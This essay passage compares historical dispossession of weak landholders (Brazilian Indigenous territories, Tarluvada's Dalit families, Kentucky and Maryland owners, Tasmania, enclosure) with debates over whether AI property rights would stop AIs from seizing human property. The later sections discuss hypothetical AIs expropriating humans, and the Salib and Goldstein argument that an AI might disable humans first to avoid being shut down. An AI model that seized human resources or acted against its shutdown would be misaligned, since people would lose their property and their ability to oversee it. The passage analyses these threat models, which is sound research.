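| West | All of Brazil, 1986–2021 | Recognised territories and similar land | Clearing falls by 0.05 percent on average |

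The earliest of these studies, *Indigenous Land Rights and Deforestation* (BenYishay, Heuser and colleagues, 2016), examined a programme that began in 1995 and recognised several hundred communities. It found no change in how green the land looked from space, even where communities had received help with patrols and enforcement. BenYishay, Heuser and colleagues noted that little clearing would have taken place there anyway. Duarte, Peres and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing natural vegetation loss in Amazonia critically depends on the formal recognition*, object that these satellite images were too coarse to show most clearings. They used images about 130 times finer in each direction. The same objection applies to the best-known evidence that recognition works, because Baragwanath and Bayi also used squares about 4 kilometres wide.

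Duarte and colleagues found that each stage of recognition reduced clearing, which contradicts Baragwanath and Bayi's finding that only the last stage does. Benzeev, Zhang and colleagues (2023) support Baragwanath and Bayi in *Formalizing tenure of Indigenous lands improved forest outcomes in the Atlantic Forest*. They studied a region near the coast where most of the forest had disappeared long ago, and found no clear improvement until territories had completed all the steps, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *When indigenous communities have legal land rights, Brazilian forest benefits* (2023).

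West (2024), in *Formal designation of Brazilian indigenous lands linked to small but consistent reductions*, found by far the smallest positive effect, and no sign that clearing had moved elsewhere. da Silva Neto, Cavalcante and Bernabé (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Formal Designation of Brazilian Indigenous Lands"*, confirmed the results using other methods.

West's average and the border estimate can both be right, because most Indigenous land is remote and recognition cannot prevent clearing that nobody was planning. Duarte and colleagues report that recognised territories in the Amazon had lost less than 2 percent of their forest by 2020, while the land outside had lost about 20 percent. Recognition can prevent more clearing near a border that ranchers have reached. The claim about weak holders applies there because outsiders want the land, and the border studies suggest that full recognition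 gives those holders more protection.

### Gold and a government that stopped enforcing the law

Under President Jair Bolsonaro (2019–2022), the law on recognised territories stayed the same, but the government enforced it much less. Silva-Junior, Silva and colleagues (2023) found in *Brazilian Amazon indigenous territories under deforestation pressure* that clearing inside territories was 195 percent higher in 2019–2021 than in 2013–2018, and that it had moved about 2 kilometres further in from the borders. Most of these territories already had full recognition.

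They attribute the increase mainly to illegal mining, but their own figures don't support this. Mining accounted for 1 percent of the clearing that satellite alerts detected in 2016 and 14 percent in 2021. Even if it reached 19 percent in early 2022, most of the clearing had other causes, such as cattle ranching. Mining also pollutes rivers and spreads malaria, so a map of clearing understates its harm.

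The price of gold rose by more than 30 percent over the same years, so value rose while enforcement weakened. The years after 2022 help to separate the two effects. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office in 2023 and sent forces to remove thousands of miners from Yanomami territory in the far north, which had been fully recognised since 1992. Between August 2023 and March 2024, clearing in Indigenous lands in the Amazon fell by 42 percent, according to Rainforest Foundation US's *Deforestation in Brazil's Amazonian Indigenous lands decreased by 42%*, which cites the Brazilian research institute Imazon and suggests that removing invaders may have been decisive. Gold was even more expensive by then than in 2021. Clearing also fell elsewhere in the Amazon, so the drop may reflect tougher enforcement in general rather than anything specific to Indigenous land.

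### The 1988 cut-off date

Farmers and their allies in Congress have tried to limit which territories Brazil can recognise by arguing for a *marco temporal*, or time limit. Under this rule, Indigenous peoples could claim only land that they occupied, or were already disputing, on 5 October 1988, the day the constitution took effect. A people whom settlers had driven out in 1950 and who had been too weak to sue would have no claim, and their loss would become permanent.

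The farmers have good reason to want a cut-off date. Many of them hold titles that Brazilian states sold to their parents or grandparents, and without a cut-off they cannot know whether someone will claim their farm. But a cut-off would leave the people who lost the land to bear all the harm from the states' mistakes.

The Supreme Court rejected the time limit in September 2023. Congress passed a law restoring it within days, Lula vetoed that part, and Congress overrode him in December. In December 2025 the Court struck down the time limit again. Correio Braziliense's *Gilmar vota para manter íntegra de decisão sobre marco temporal* (2026) reports that the Court invalidated the law, but Jovem Pan's *Fachin suspende julgamento de recursos contra decisão sobre Marco Temporal* (2026) reports that it kept most of the other provisions. The Court also gave the government ten years to finish all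 pending claims, with monthly payments to the communities if it misses the deadline. In the same month the Senate voted to write the time limit into the constitution, which would also need the lower house's approval.

The provisions the Court kept could matter as much as the one it removed. Under its 2023 ruling, farmers on land already in dispute in 1988 could receive compensation only for buildings and crops. The 2025 ruling lets farmers also claim the value of the land if they can show the state granted it. They may also stay until the government pays them, according to TNOnline's *STF retoma nesta sexta (7) julgamento de recursos sobre Lei do Marco*.

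This makes recognition more expensive where land is more valuable. Suppose the government has 100 million reais a year for compensation, and farmers in a typical disputed territory have buildings and crops worth 10 million on land worth 40 million. If the government pays only for the buildings and crops, it can compensate the farmers in ten territories a year. If it also pays for the land, it can do so in two, or in only one if land prices double. The communities would keep their legal right to the land, but they would wait longer to get it if its value rose.

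Indigenous organisations and several parties appealed. According to O Dia's *Mendes vota para manter íntegra da invalidação do marco temporal* (2026), the organisation APIB told the Court that land conflicts had worsened since the ruling, and objected that the Court had weakened the duty to consult Indigenous peoples on laws that affect them. Justice Gilmar Mendes replied that consulting more than 391 ethnic groups would make legislating impossible. Justice Cristiano Zanin wanted to return to the narrower compensation rules of 2023. According to Jovem Pan's *STF julga recursos contra partes da decisão que anulou marco temporal* (2026), seven justices had still to vote when the Court resumed voting on 7 August 2026, and the session was due to end on 18 August.

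### Legal form or enforcement?

Cambodia's 2001 law offered indigenous communities collective titles that outsiders could not buy, a protection close to the one in Brazil's constitution. It protected few of them because the government that had to issue the titles was also leasing out the forest. A collective title needed years of paperwork while a concession needed one signature, so officials who did nothing were in effect deciding in the company's favour. In Brazil, the power to recognise or block indigenous land is divided among the president, Congress and the courts. The Supreme Court has twice rejected the time limit, the second time overruling Congress.

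The legal form still matters because it determines how people can lose their land. Nobody can buy out the members of a Brazilian territory one at a time, and a lender cannot take the land for a debt. Outsiders have to invade it, and whether the members keep it then depends on whether the government removes the invaders. *Land tenure drives Brazil's deforestation rates across socio-environmental contexts* (Pacheco and Meyer, 2022) found that public land with no clear legal status lost more forest than any other kind in most of the settings it examined. Invaders of such land can hope to gain legal title to it as well as a harvest.

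The protection has drawbacks. Residents of Amazon Indigenous territories cannot mortgage their land, and some might have preferred a lease or a mine to an intact forest. In the 2000s, incomes, literacy and sanitation generally improved less there than in areas under other uses, though remoteness and poor public services may explain much of this.

The comparison with Cambodia also makes Brazil's record look better than it is, because Brazil has recognised Indigenous land most easily where farmers wanted it least. About 98 percent of Brazil's Indigenous land by area lies in the Amazon region. In the south and centre-west, where settlers took the best farmland generations ago, the recognised territories are mostly small, and many of the remaining claims have been unresolved for decades.

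## AI demand for land and the argument over human property

Rubber and gold drew outsiders into the forests of Cambodia and Brazil. Since about 2022, companies that build artificial intelligence have also been looking for land, for data centres and the power lines that supply them. They need much less than a plantation does. Google and its partners are taking about 600 acres (240 hectares) at three sites near Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, just above the 200 hectares at which researchers start to call a deal large. But a data centre has to be close to a strong power grid, fast cables and often water, so buyers want particular sites and will pay far more for them than farmers would.

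### Government-granted land at Tarluvada

The largest of the three Indian sites is 308 acres at the village of Tarluvada. In the 1970s the state of Andhra Pradesh gave part of this land to about 50 landless families. They were Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, whom other villagers had long kept from owning land. Each family received about two acres under a conditional title called a D-patta. A 1977 state law banned the transfer of such land.

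In BehanBox's *The Data Center Has Taken Everything*, two of the holders, Pyla Kondamma and Relli Ramakrishna, describe how the families spent nearly ten years clearing rocks and thickets, then grew cashews, mangoes and vegetables. In mid-2025 officials offered to survey the plots and correct errors in the records, which the families had wanted for decades. The women say they learned only later that a company was coming. When Ramakrishna refused to leave, an official told her, "It's government land, and the government can reclaim it whenever necessary." Families who refused would lose the compensation as well. Fifteen of the 50 gave in early, and the rest followed.

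On this account the families were forced to sell, but others in the village describe it differently. The village head, a member of the state's ruling party, said all but four or five farmers were willing to give up their land, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Land acquisition for Google picks up in Tarluwada*. A farmer who gave up 4.08 acres of D-patta land told Deccan Chronicle he was satisfied with the terms. Officials also point to written consent from 51 holders, according to *Tarluvada IT Hub* by the student writer Yasaswini (2026). These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a holder who expects to lose the land either way has good reason to sign.

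India's land acquisition law of 2013 normally requires a social impact study and the consent of 70 to 80 percent of the affected families. According to BehanBox's *Distributing Land Like Candy* (2026), Andhra Pradesh had exempted projects in industrial corridors from both requirements. The 1977 ban had kept private buyers away from the families, but the state could still take the land back and pass it to a company. The families therefore had only one lawful buyer, the state, as the Māori had under pre-emption.

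The state's offer depended on what land papers people had. The areas in the table come from the newspaper's breakdown of the site, and the rates come from Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Starts Paying Farmers Providing Land for Google Data Centre* and Yasaswini.

| Status of the land | Acres | First basic rate per acre | Revised basic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-patta | 111 | 1.7 million rupees | 2 million rupees |
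| Occupied without a record | 88 | 850,000 rupees | 1 million rupees |
| Vacant | 101 | None | None |
| Unclaimed | 7 | None | None |

People without a record got half the rate of those with a conditional title. None of the land had full private title, so the site offers no comparison with stronger owners. The table probably also explains why published estimates of the Dalit families' land range from 110 to about 204 acres, since the higher figure includes land that people farmed without a record.

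The state paid D-patta holders two and a half times the basic rate, or 5 million rupees an acre, which some villagers considered less than the market value (The Business Standard's *Giant data centre over land belonging to Dalits sparking protests*). Officials later cut the cash to 4 million rupees and promised a fifth of an acre of other land for each acre taken, plus a contract job and a shop for each household. Kondamma says that almost eight months after giving up their land, the families had received only part of the cash and none of the promised land, jobs or shops. Ramakrishna's family gave up four acres and has received money for two.

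Even so, the cash was worth more than the farm income it replaced. Kondamma's family earned about 80,000 rupees an acre each year after expenses. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that made an acre worth about 800,000 rupees to them. They were promised 4 million, which would bring in 80,000 a year even at 2 percent interest. By this measure the holders received some of the gain, although they could not refuse the deal.

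The measure leaves out the cost of starting again. Kondamma points out that five or six children would have to divide the money, leaving none of them enough to buy a farm. *Struggling with water scarcity* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, reports that land prices in the area have risen by more than 45 percent. She expects that without land she would depend on wage work at about 300 rupees a day.

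The village head also said that brokers had offered 11.5 million rupees an acre. If that was the land's true value to a buyer, the holders' share of the gain was about 30 percent. But the offers are poor evidence of the land's open-market price. Officials called such offers false promises, and someone had already complained to the police about the brokers. Since the law banned sales, the brokers may have hoped to collect the compensation themselves.

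### Owners with full title in the United States

Landowners in Mason County, Kentucky, could refuse to sell. In April 2025 a company that did not reveal its name offered Ida Huddleston and her daughter Delsia Bare more than $26 million for nearly half of their family's 1,200 acres. Financial Express' *US Kentucky family turns down $26 million land deal* reports that this was about ten times the usual price of farmland there. The family refused. Tim Grosser, a cattle farmer, also turned down as much as $35,000 an acre, even after the company told him to name his own price. In October 2026 the Huddleston family still had its land, while the county had approved agreements for a Meta data centre planned on about 2,900 acres, according to EconoTimes' *Kentucky Family Keeps Farmland as Meta Data Center Plan Advances*.

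The Kentucky offer works out at $43,000 an acre or more. That is close to the price at Tarluvada, where AFP reported that a farmer received over $82,000 for two acres, or about $41,000 an acre. But Tarluvada is just outside a city of 2.5 million people, where land would normally cost much more than in rural Kentucky, so the Indian holders may have got a worse deal.

Neither price would have made much difference to the buyer. At $41,000 an acre, all 308 acres at Tarluvada would cost about $13 million, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $15 billion Google has promised to invest. Developers can therefore afford to pay well, but a government that can take the land has little reason to make them do so.

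Landowners can refuse a data centre more easily than a power line. A developer whose offer is turned down can look for another farm, but a power line needs an unbroken strip of land, so one owner could block it, as one owner could once block an English enclosure. American states often deal with this by letting electricity companies use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation.

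The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a power line that would run 67 miles through three counties in a strip 150 feet wide, or about 1,200 acres. The regional grid operator considers the line necessary because data centres in northern Virginia need more power and old power plants are closing. Opponents say there are alternatives, and that the line would mainly serve Virginia. Many landowners refused to let the developer, PSEG, survey their land, and the company took about 300 of them to court in 2025.

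Maryland landowners argued that PSEG could not enter their land to survey for the Piedmont power line until it had the power of eminent domain, which required a certificate from the state (WYPR, *Maryland land owners appeal MPRP court orders*, 2025). But the state would not consider the certificate until PSEG had surveyed the land. A federal judge allowed the surveys in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld his order in August 2026. All 117 owners who appealed lost, and the judge fined one resident $2,000 for obstructing surveyors, according to *A Federal Court Just Admitted the Piedmont "Emergency" Might Be Fake* by Michael Phillips, a local writer who opposes the line. Sixty owners have since asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and a property-rights group is representing them for free (Condon, *Landowners petition U.S. Supreme Court in Piedmont power line case*).

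These owners' titles have not kept surveyors out, but they have slowed the project. PSEG missed its March 2026 deadline for the survey results, and state reviewers then said they could not finish before March 2027 (WYPR's *New application deadline sought for Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project* (2026)). PSEG is under contract to have the line working by June 2027. If Maryland approves the line, the owners will probably keep their farms and receive payment for the strip it crosses, though it could affect the rest of a farm. Melvin Baile Jr., who sprays his corn from a helicopter, fears he could not do so near the wires.

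Another developer, NextEra, is seeking eminent domain in Pennsylvania for part of a 107-mile power line to northern Virginia, according to The Allegheny Front's *Energy company wants eminent domain for power lines in SW Pa*.

These cases are thin evidence about weak holders in general. Reporters covered the disputes because people objected, and India and the United States differ in much more than their land titles. The cases suggest that full title protects an owner well against a private buyer but much less against one that can use the state's power. They do not show that weaker holders are usually paid less for the same land. Testing that would require prices for neighbouring plots with different titles, sold to the same developer.

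### Assadi's case for AI property rights

In these disputes, people and companies compete for land that AI will use. Some writers ask, more speculatively, what would happen to human property if AI systems did nearly all the work. People would then live on income from what they owned, such as rent and dividends. They might own a great deal but have little power to defend it, which would make them weak holders.

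Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that giving AIs the right to earn wages and own property would make them less likely to rob or kill humans. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. In his view, property is secure because everyone expects everyone else to respect it. If AIs took all human property, each AI would have to wonder whether it would be next. Even an AI that felt safe would find less to buy, because others would work and invest less.

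Assadi's example is Alaska, whose property he values at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a civil war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that it would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also cites the Bolsheviks' seizure of factories and crops between 1918 and 1921, after which Russian industrial output had fallen by about 80 percent. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the seizures cannot explain the whole drop.

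Suppose humans own 10 percent of the world's wealth and AIs own 90 percent. If the AIs took the human share, and the resulting fear reduced the value of all property by more than 10 percent, the AIs would end up poorer. If humans owned 1 percent, a fall of just over 1 percent would be enough. So the smaller the human share, the less fear it takes to make the seizure unprofitable. But if the seizure frightened nobody, the AIs would gain even from taking a tiny share.

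Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if a single AI could defeat everyone else, because it would have no other owners to worry about. He puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software, which could produce such an AI, at 5 to 10 percent. The argument would also fail if AIs could coordinate perfectly, since they would no longer need property rules to deal with one another. Assadi doubts they could, because they would still have private information and trouble binding themselves to promises. He expects AIs to join the economy gradually and to have different abilities, and therefore to depend on the same legal system as humans. He points out that Amazon does not seize the stall of a man selling ice cream on a beach, although it is far better organised than he is.

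### Filan's objections

Daniel Filan questioned Assadi about this on his AI risk podcast, AXRP, in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Alaskans work and invest, so taking their property would discourage useful activity, but humans in Assadi's scenario produce nothing. The AIs could therefore take property only from those who do no useful work, and an AI that was still working would have no reason to worry.

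Assadi replies that today's useful AI will be obsolete one day. Suppose there are three generations of AI, and the oldest still does some simple work. If the oldest AI helps establish that idle owners can be robbed, it will lose its own savings when newer models replace it. The most advanced AIs might also leave human property alone because taking it could frighten the older models they still employ, which could then strike or ask for higher wages.

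Filan then pointed out that AIs would gain more from conquest than humans do. An AI that takes a weaker AI's computers can run more copies of itself on them, while a state that conquers Alaska cannot fill it with copies of its citizens. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own. Filan thought owners of valuable computers would protect them better.

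His third worry was that one breach could lead to more. In his example, 100 AIs each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, which made the chance that at least one would do so about 39 percent. After that, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed that this was a concern, but thought the AIs might police one another to protect the system.

Filan's first objection, that taking human property would not frighten anyone who mattered, is the most important for the argument. Land history can test whether it is plausible.

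### Did taking land frighten other owners?

Assadi thinks that groups that rationally expropriate less sophisticated ones often do not share a legal system with them. But English landowners and commoners had the same Parliament, courts and language, and labourers still lost fuel and grazing to enclosure without payment. Other owners did not panic, and landowners went on borrowing and spending heavily on fences, roads and drains.

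Large landowners had little to fear from enclosure because Parliament counted consent by the value of property. Cottagers could not outvote the owner of half a parish, so he knew he would not be the next to lose his land. A rule like this can take land from weak holders without worrying strong ones, as long as everyone can see in advance whom it will affect.

Assadi could reply that he is writing about total expropriation. Parliament gave legal owners land in exchange for their rights, which supports his view that a shared legal system limits what the strong can take. But the weakest people lost everything they had on the common, and future lawmakers could similarly keep property law in general while changing a rule that mattered only to humans.

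Some existing rules let a majority buy out a minority. Under British company law, a bidder whose takeover offer is accepted for 90 percent of the shares it covers can force the remaining holders to sell, normally on the same terms. Investors do not regard this as a threat to property. If AIs owned most of a company, they could use such a rule against its human shareholders without alarming each other. The human shareholders would normally get the same price as everyone else, so they would lose the power to refuse but not necessarily any money.

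Taking land from outsiders seems to have frightened other owners even less. In 1836 the Senate ratified the treaty that removed the Cherokee, and Americans bought about 20 million acres of federal land. Easy credit drove much of that boom, but the buyers evidently trusted their titles. In Kenya, the ordinance of 1915 weakened Africans' land rights while strengthening those of settlers.

Assadi calls the rationality of Cherokee removal "highly debatable". He blames removal on racism and a lack of police to control settlers, and argues that it did Americans great harm because other tribes stopped trusting the government. He is right that Jefferson's policy of persuading tribes to farm, then buying the land they no longer needed, was a possible alternative. But the government could have policed the settlers, and the later harm is hard to measure. Removal could also have benefited the Georgians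 who demanded it while harming the country as a whole, since federal taxpayers paid for it. Similarly, a group of AIs that gained from taking human property might leave others to bear the losses.

Zimbabwe offers better evidence for Assadi. From 2000 its government took most of the country's large, white-owned farms without paying for the land. Many of the owners had registered titles, which banks had accepted as security for loans. Farm credit became scarce, production fell steeply, and the wider economy shrank for most of a decade. Drought and bad economic policy also contributed to the decline. Unlike the humans in Filan's objection, these owners produced a large part of the country's exports, and the government had attacked the kind of title that other people's loans depended on.

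The historical cases suggest that owners become afraid when people like themselves lose property, and much less afraid when the victims have a different legal status. Assadi and Filan disagree about whether AIs would see human shareholders as owners like themselves. Giving AIs and humans the same kind of title, as Assadi proposes, would make it harder to distinguish between them.

### Tasmania

Assadi thinks the British colonisation of Tasmania, an island south of Australia, is the most plausible case of a total expropriation that was clearly rational. He writes that rising seas had isolated the Tasmanians about 12,000 years earlier and that they had lost almost all their technology. They had no authorities the British could negotiate with. Europeans slaughtered them in a brief war and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out.

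Historians of the Black War, which lasted from the mid-1820s to the early 1830s, dispute much of this account but agree that land was central to the war. In the 1820s settlers moved large flocks of sheep onto the grasslands between Hobart and Launceston, where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroos and kept the country open by burning it. In a 2014 history of the war, Nicholas Clements found that Aboriginal fighters had killed more than 200 colonists. He thinks colonists killed at least several hundred Aboriginal people. Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 that the records supported only about 120 killings of Aboriginal people, but most specialists think many went unrecorded.

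The British eventually negotiated. Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur first tried to divide the island, then declared martial law. In 1830 he sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts in a long line, an operation that cost around £30,000 and captured two people. The war ended largely through George Augustus Robinson, a builder who travelled with Aboriginal guides, learned some of their language and persuaded the remaining groups to come in.

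Henry Reynolds, a historian of frontier conflict, argues that these groups believed they had made an agreement with the government. In 1846 survivors on Flinders Island, where the government had sent about 200 people, petitioned Queen Victoria. They wrote that they had given up their country freely after defending themselves, and that they had kept their side of the bargain. By 1847 only 47 people were left at the settlement, and disease had killed most of the others. Thousands of people today are descended from Aboriginal Tasmanians, many through Aboriginal women who had lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

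The government also probably did not think it had chosen the cheapest course. Arthur later told his superiors in London that failing to make a treaty at the start had been a fatal error. But the settlers profited greatly, and their own titles were not in danger.

If Reynolds is right, Tasmania is a worse precedent for humans than Assadi thinks. He is reassured that AIs can communicate with us, whereas humans cannot bargain with ants. In Tasmania the two sides could talk and did reach terms, but only when few Aboriginal people were left, and the survivors had no way to hold the government to its promises.

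### Workers, aristocrats and citizens

Assadi's argument does not require humans to be useful. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different case for AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that when AIs have no legal rights, humans and AIs each have reason to strike first. Humans might shut down an AI they distrust, so the AI has reason to disable them first. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides could gain more from years of trade than from a fight.

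Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to keep hiring humans for some tasks, even if AIs are better at everything, because an AI's time is best spent on what it does best. But people also use land and energy. Suppose the resources one person lives on could earn an AI 100 a day, while the person's work is worth 20 a day to it. The AI would gain by hiring the person, but it would gain more by taking the resources. In that case, trade alone would not protect the person, who would also need secure property.

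Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), doubts that owning property would keep humans in control. He compares humans to the European aristocrats who owned most of the land when industrialisation began. They were rich enough to invest in the new economy, but they lost their leading position to the people who understood and ran it. Humans who relied on AIs to manage their investments might lose control in the same way, without anyone breaking the law.

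Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, responds to such arguments by stressing that a smaller share of the world's wealth is not the same as poverty. Britain's landed families mostly kept their property through the Industrial Revolution, and many grew richer from coal, railways and urban rents. Their later losses came from falling farm prices, inheritance taxes and, in Ireland, laws that helped tenants buy the land. Irish landlords were paid for their estates, on generous terms after 1903.

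The aristocrats' history supports Barnett on wealth and Millidge on power. But the aristocrats declined when farmland became less important, whereas the claim about weak holders concerns property that others want more. Humans might own both kinds of property, with their shares in old companies losing value while AI firms compete for their land, electricity and minerals. A person whose income doubled while land and electricity prices rose tenfold could be unable to afford a house.

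*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that governments and companies respond to people partly because they rely on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to look after human interests, even if no AI ever rebelled. People who had lost economic influence would then find it harder to defend themselves politically.

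Several of the land cases fit this better than they fit Assadi's theory. Gold Coast farmers were safer while someone powerful needed their cocoa and, if Katz is right, the villagers of Chihuahua were safer while someone powerful needed their help against the Apache. General fear about the security of property seems to have played little part.

The mechanism Kulveit and his co-authors describe is slower than the seizure Assadi has in mind, so there may be time to resist it. It is also hard to test in advance. A fall in workers' share of income, or in governments' reliance on wage taxes, would be consistent with it, but either could happen for other reasons while people's rights stayed secure.

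### When the common is a text

The legal scholar James Boyle applied the word "enclosure" to the expansion of intellectual property in 2003, and Williams (October 2026) applies it to scientific writing. The comparison is limited because an article remains readable after an AI company copies it, whereas a commoner's cow can no longer graze in a fenced field. The parallel is closer when access changes, for instance if publishers close free archives to keep out AI firms, or when somebody else collects the payment. In 2024 the owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of about $10 million, and researchers who had signed over their copyright could not refuse. Cottagers who rented their grazing rights were in a similar position when the landlord received the compensation.

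### Where the comparison may fail

Most of the weak holders in these histories had rights that the stronger party's courts did not fully recognise. Many human owners today have registered titles that courts enforce, which removes the easiest excuse for taking their property, denying that they own it. But small English landowners also had good titles, and an Act of Parliament could still make them accept an exchange they opposed.

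Voting is a larger difference. Few English commoners could vote, and the Cherokee had no vote in Georgia or in Congress. Adults in democracies can vote against a law that would take their property, and AIs have no vote. As long as that remains true and elected governments control the police and army, AIs could not change the law for themselves as English landowners did. They might still influence it through their owners, by lobbying or by advising officials. People in countries without free elections would have less protection.

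Shares are also easier to spread out than land. A family at Tarluvada had all its wealth in one place, where one official could threaten it, while an investor can hold small stakes in thousands of companies in many countries. Anyone who wanted to take them all would have to change many laws at once. However, shares exist only as records in a financial system, so whoever ran that system could freeze them without sending soldiers. The Osage owned mineral rights that nobody could buy, but guardians still stole the income from their accounts.

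Humans also start from a different position from the Māori and the Kikuyu, who met a foreign power that already had its own armies, money and laws. Humans own the data centres, write the laws and train the AIs, and could shape what the AIs want. If that training worked well enough, the AIs would not want to take human property. Filan noted that companies able to train AIs to hand over their wages might not need property rights to make the AIs safe. Assadi answered that the AIs' values could drift over time, which would make property rights more important.

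Secure title protects only people who own property. The poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 percent of its wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*. If work stopped paying, most of them could not live on what they own, even if no AI took any of it. They would be in much the same position as the labourers in Shaw-Taylor's villages. They would need a new claim on the economy's output, such as a public income or a share in the companies that own the machines, and they would have to win it from governments that might need them less than they do now.
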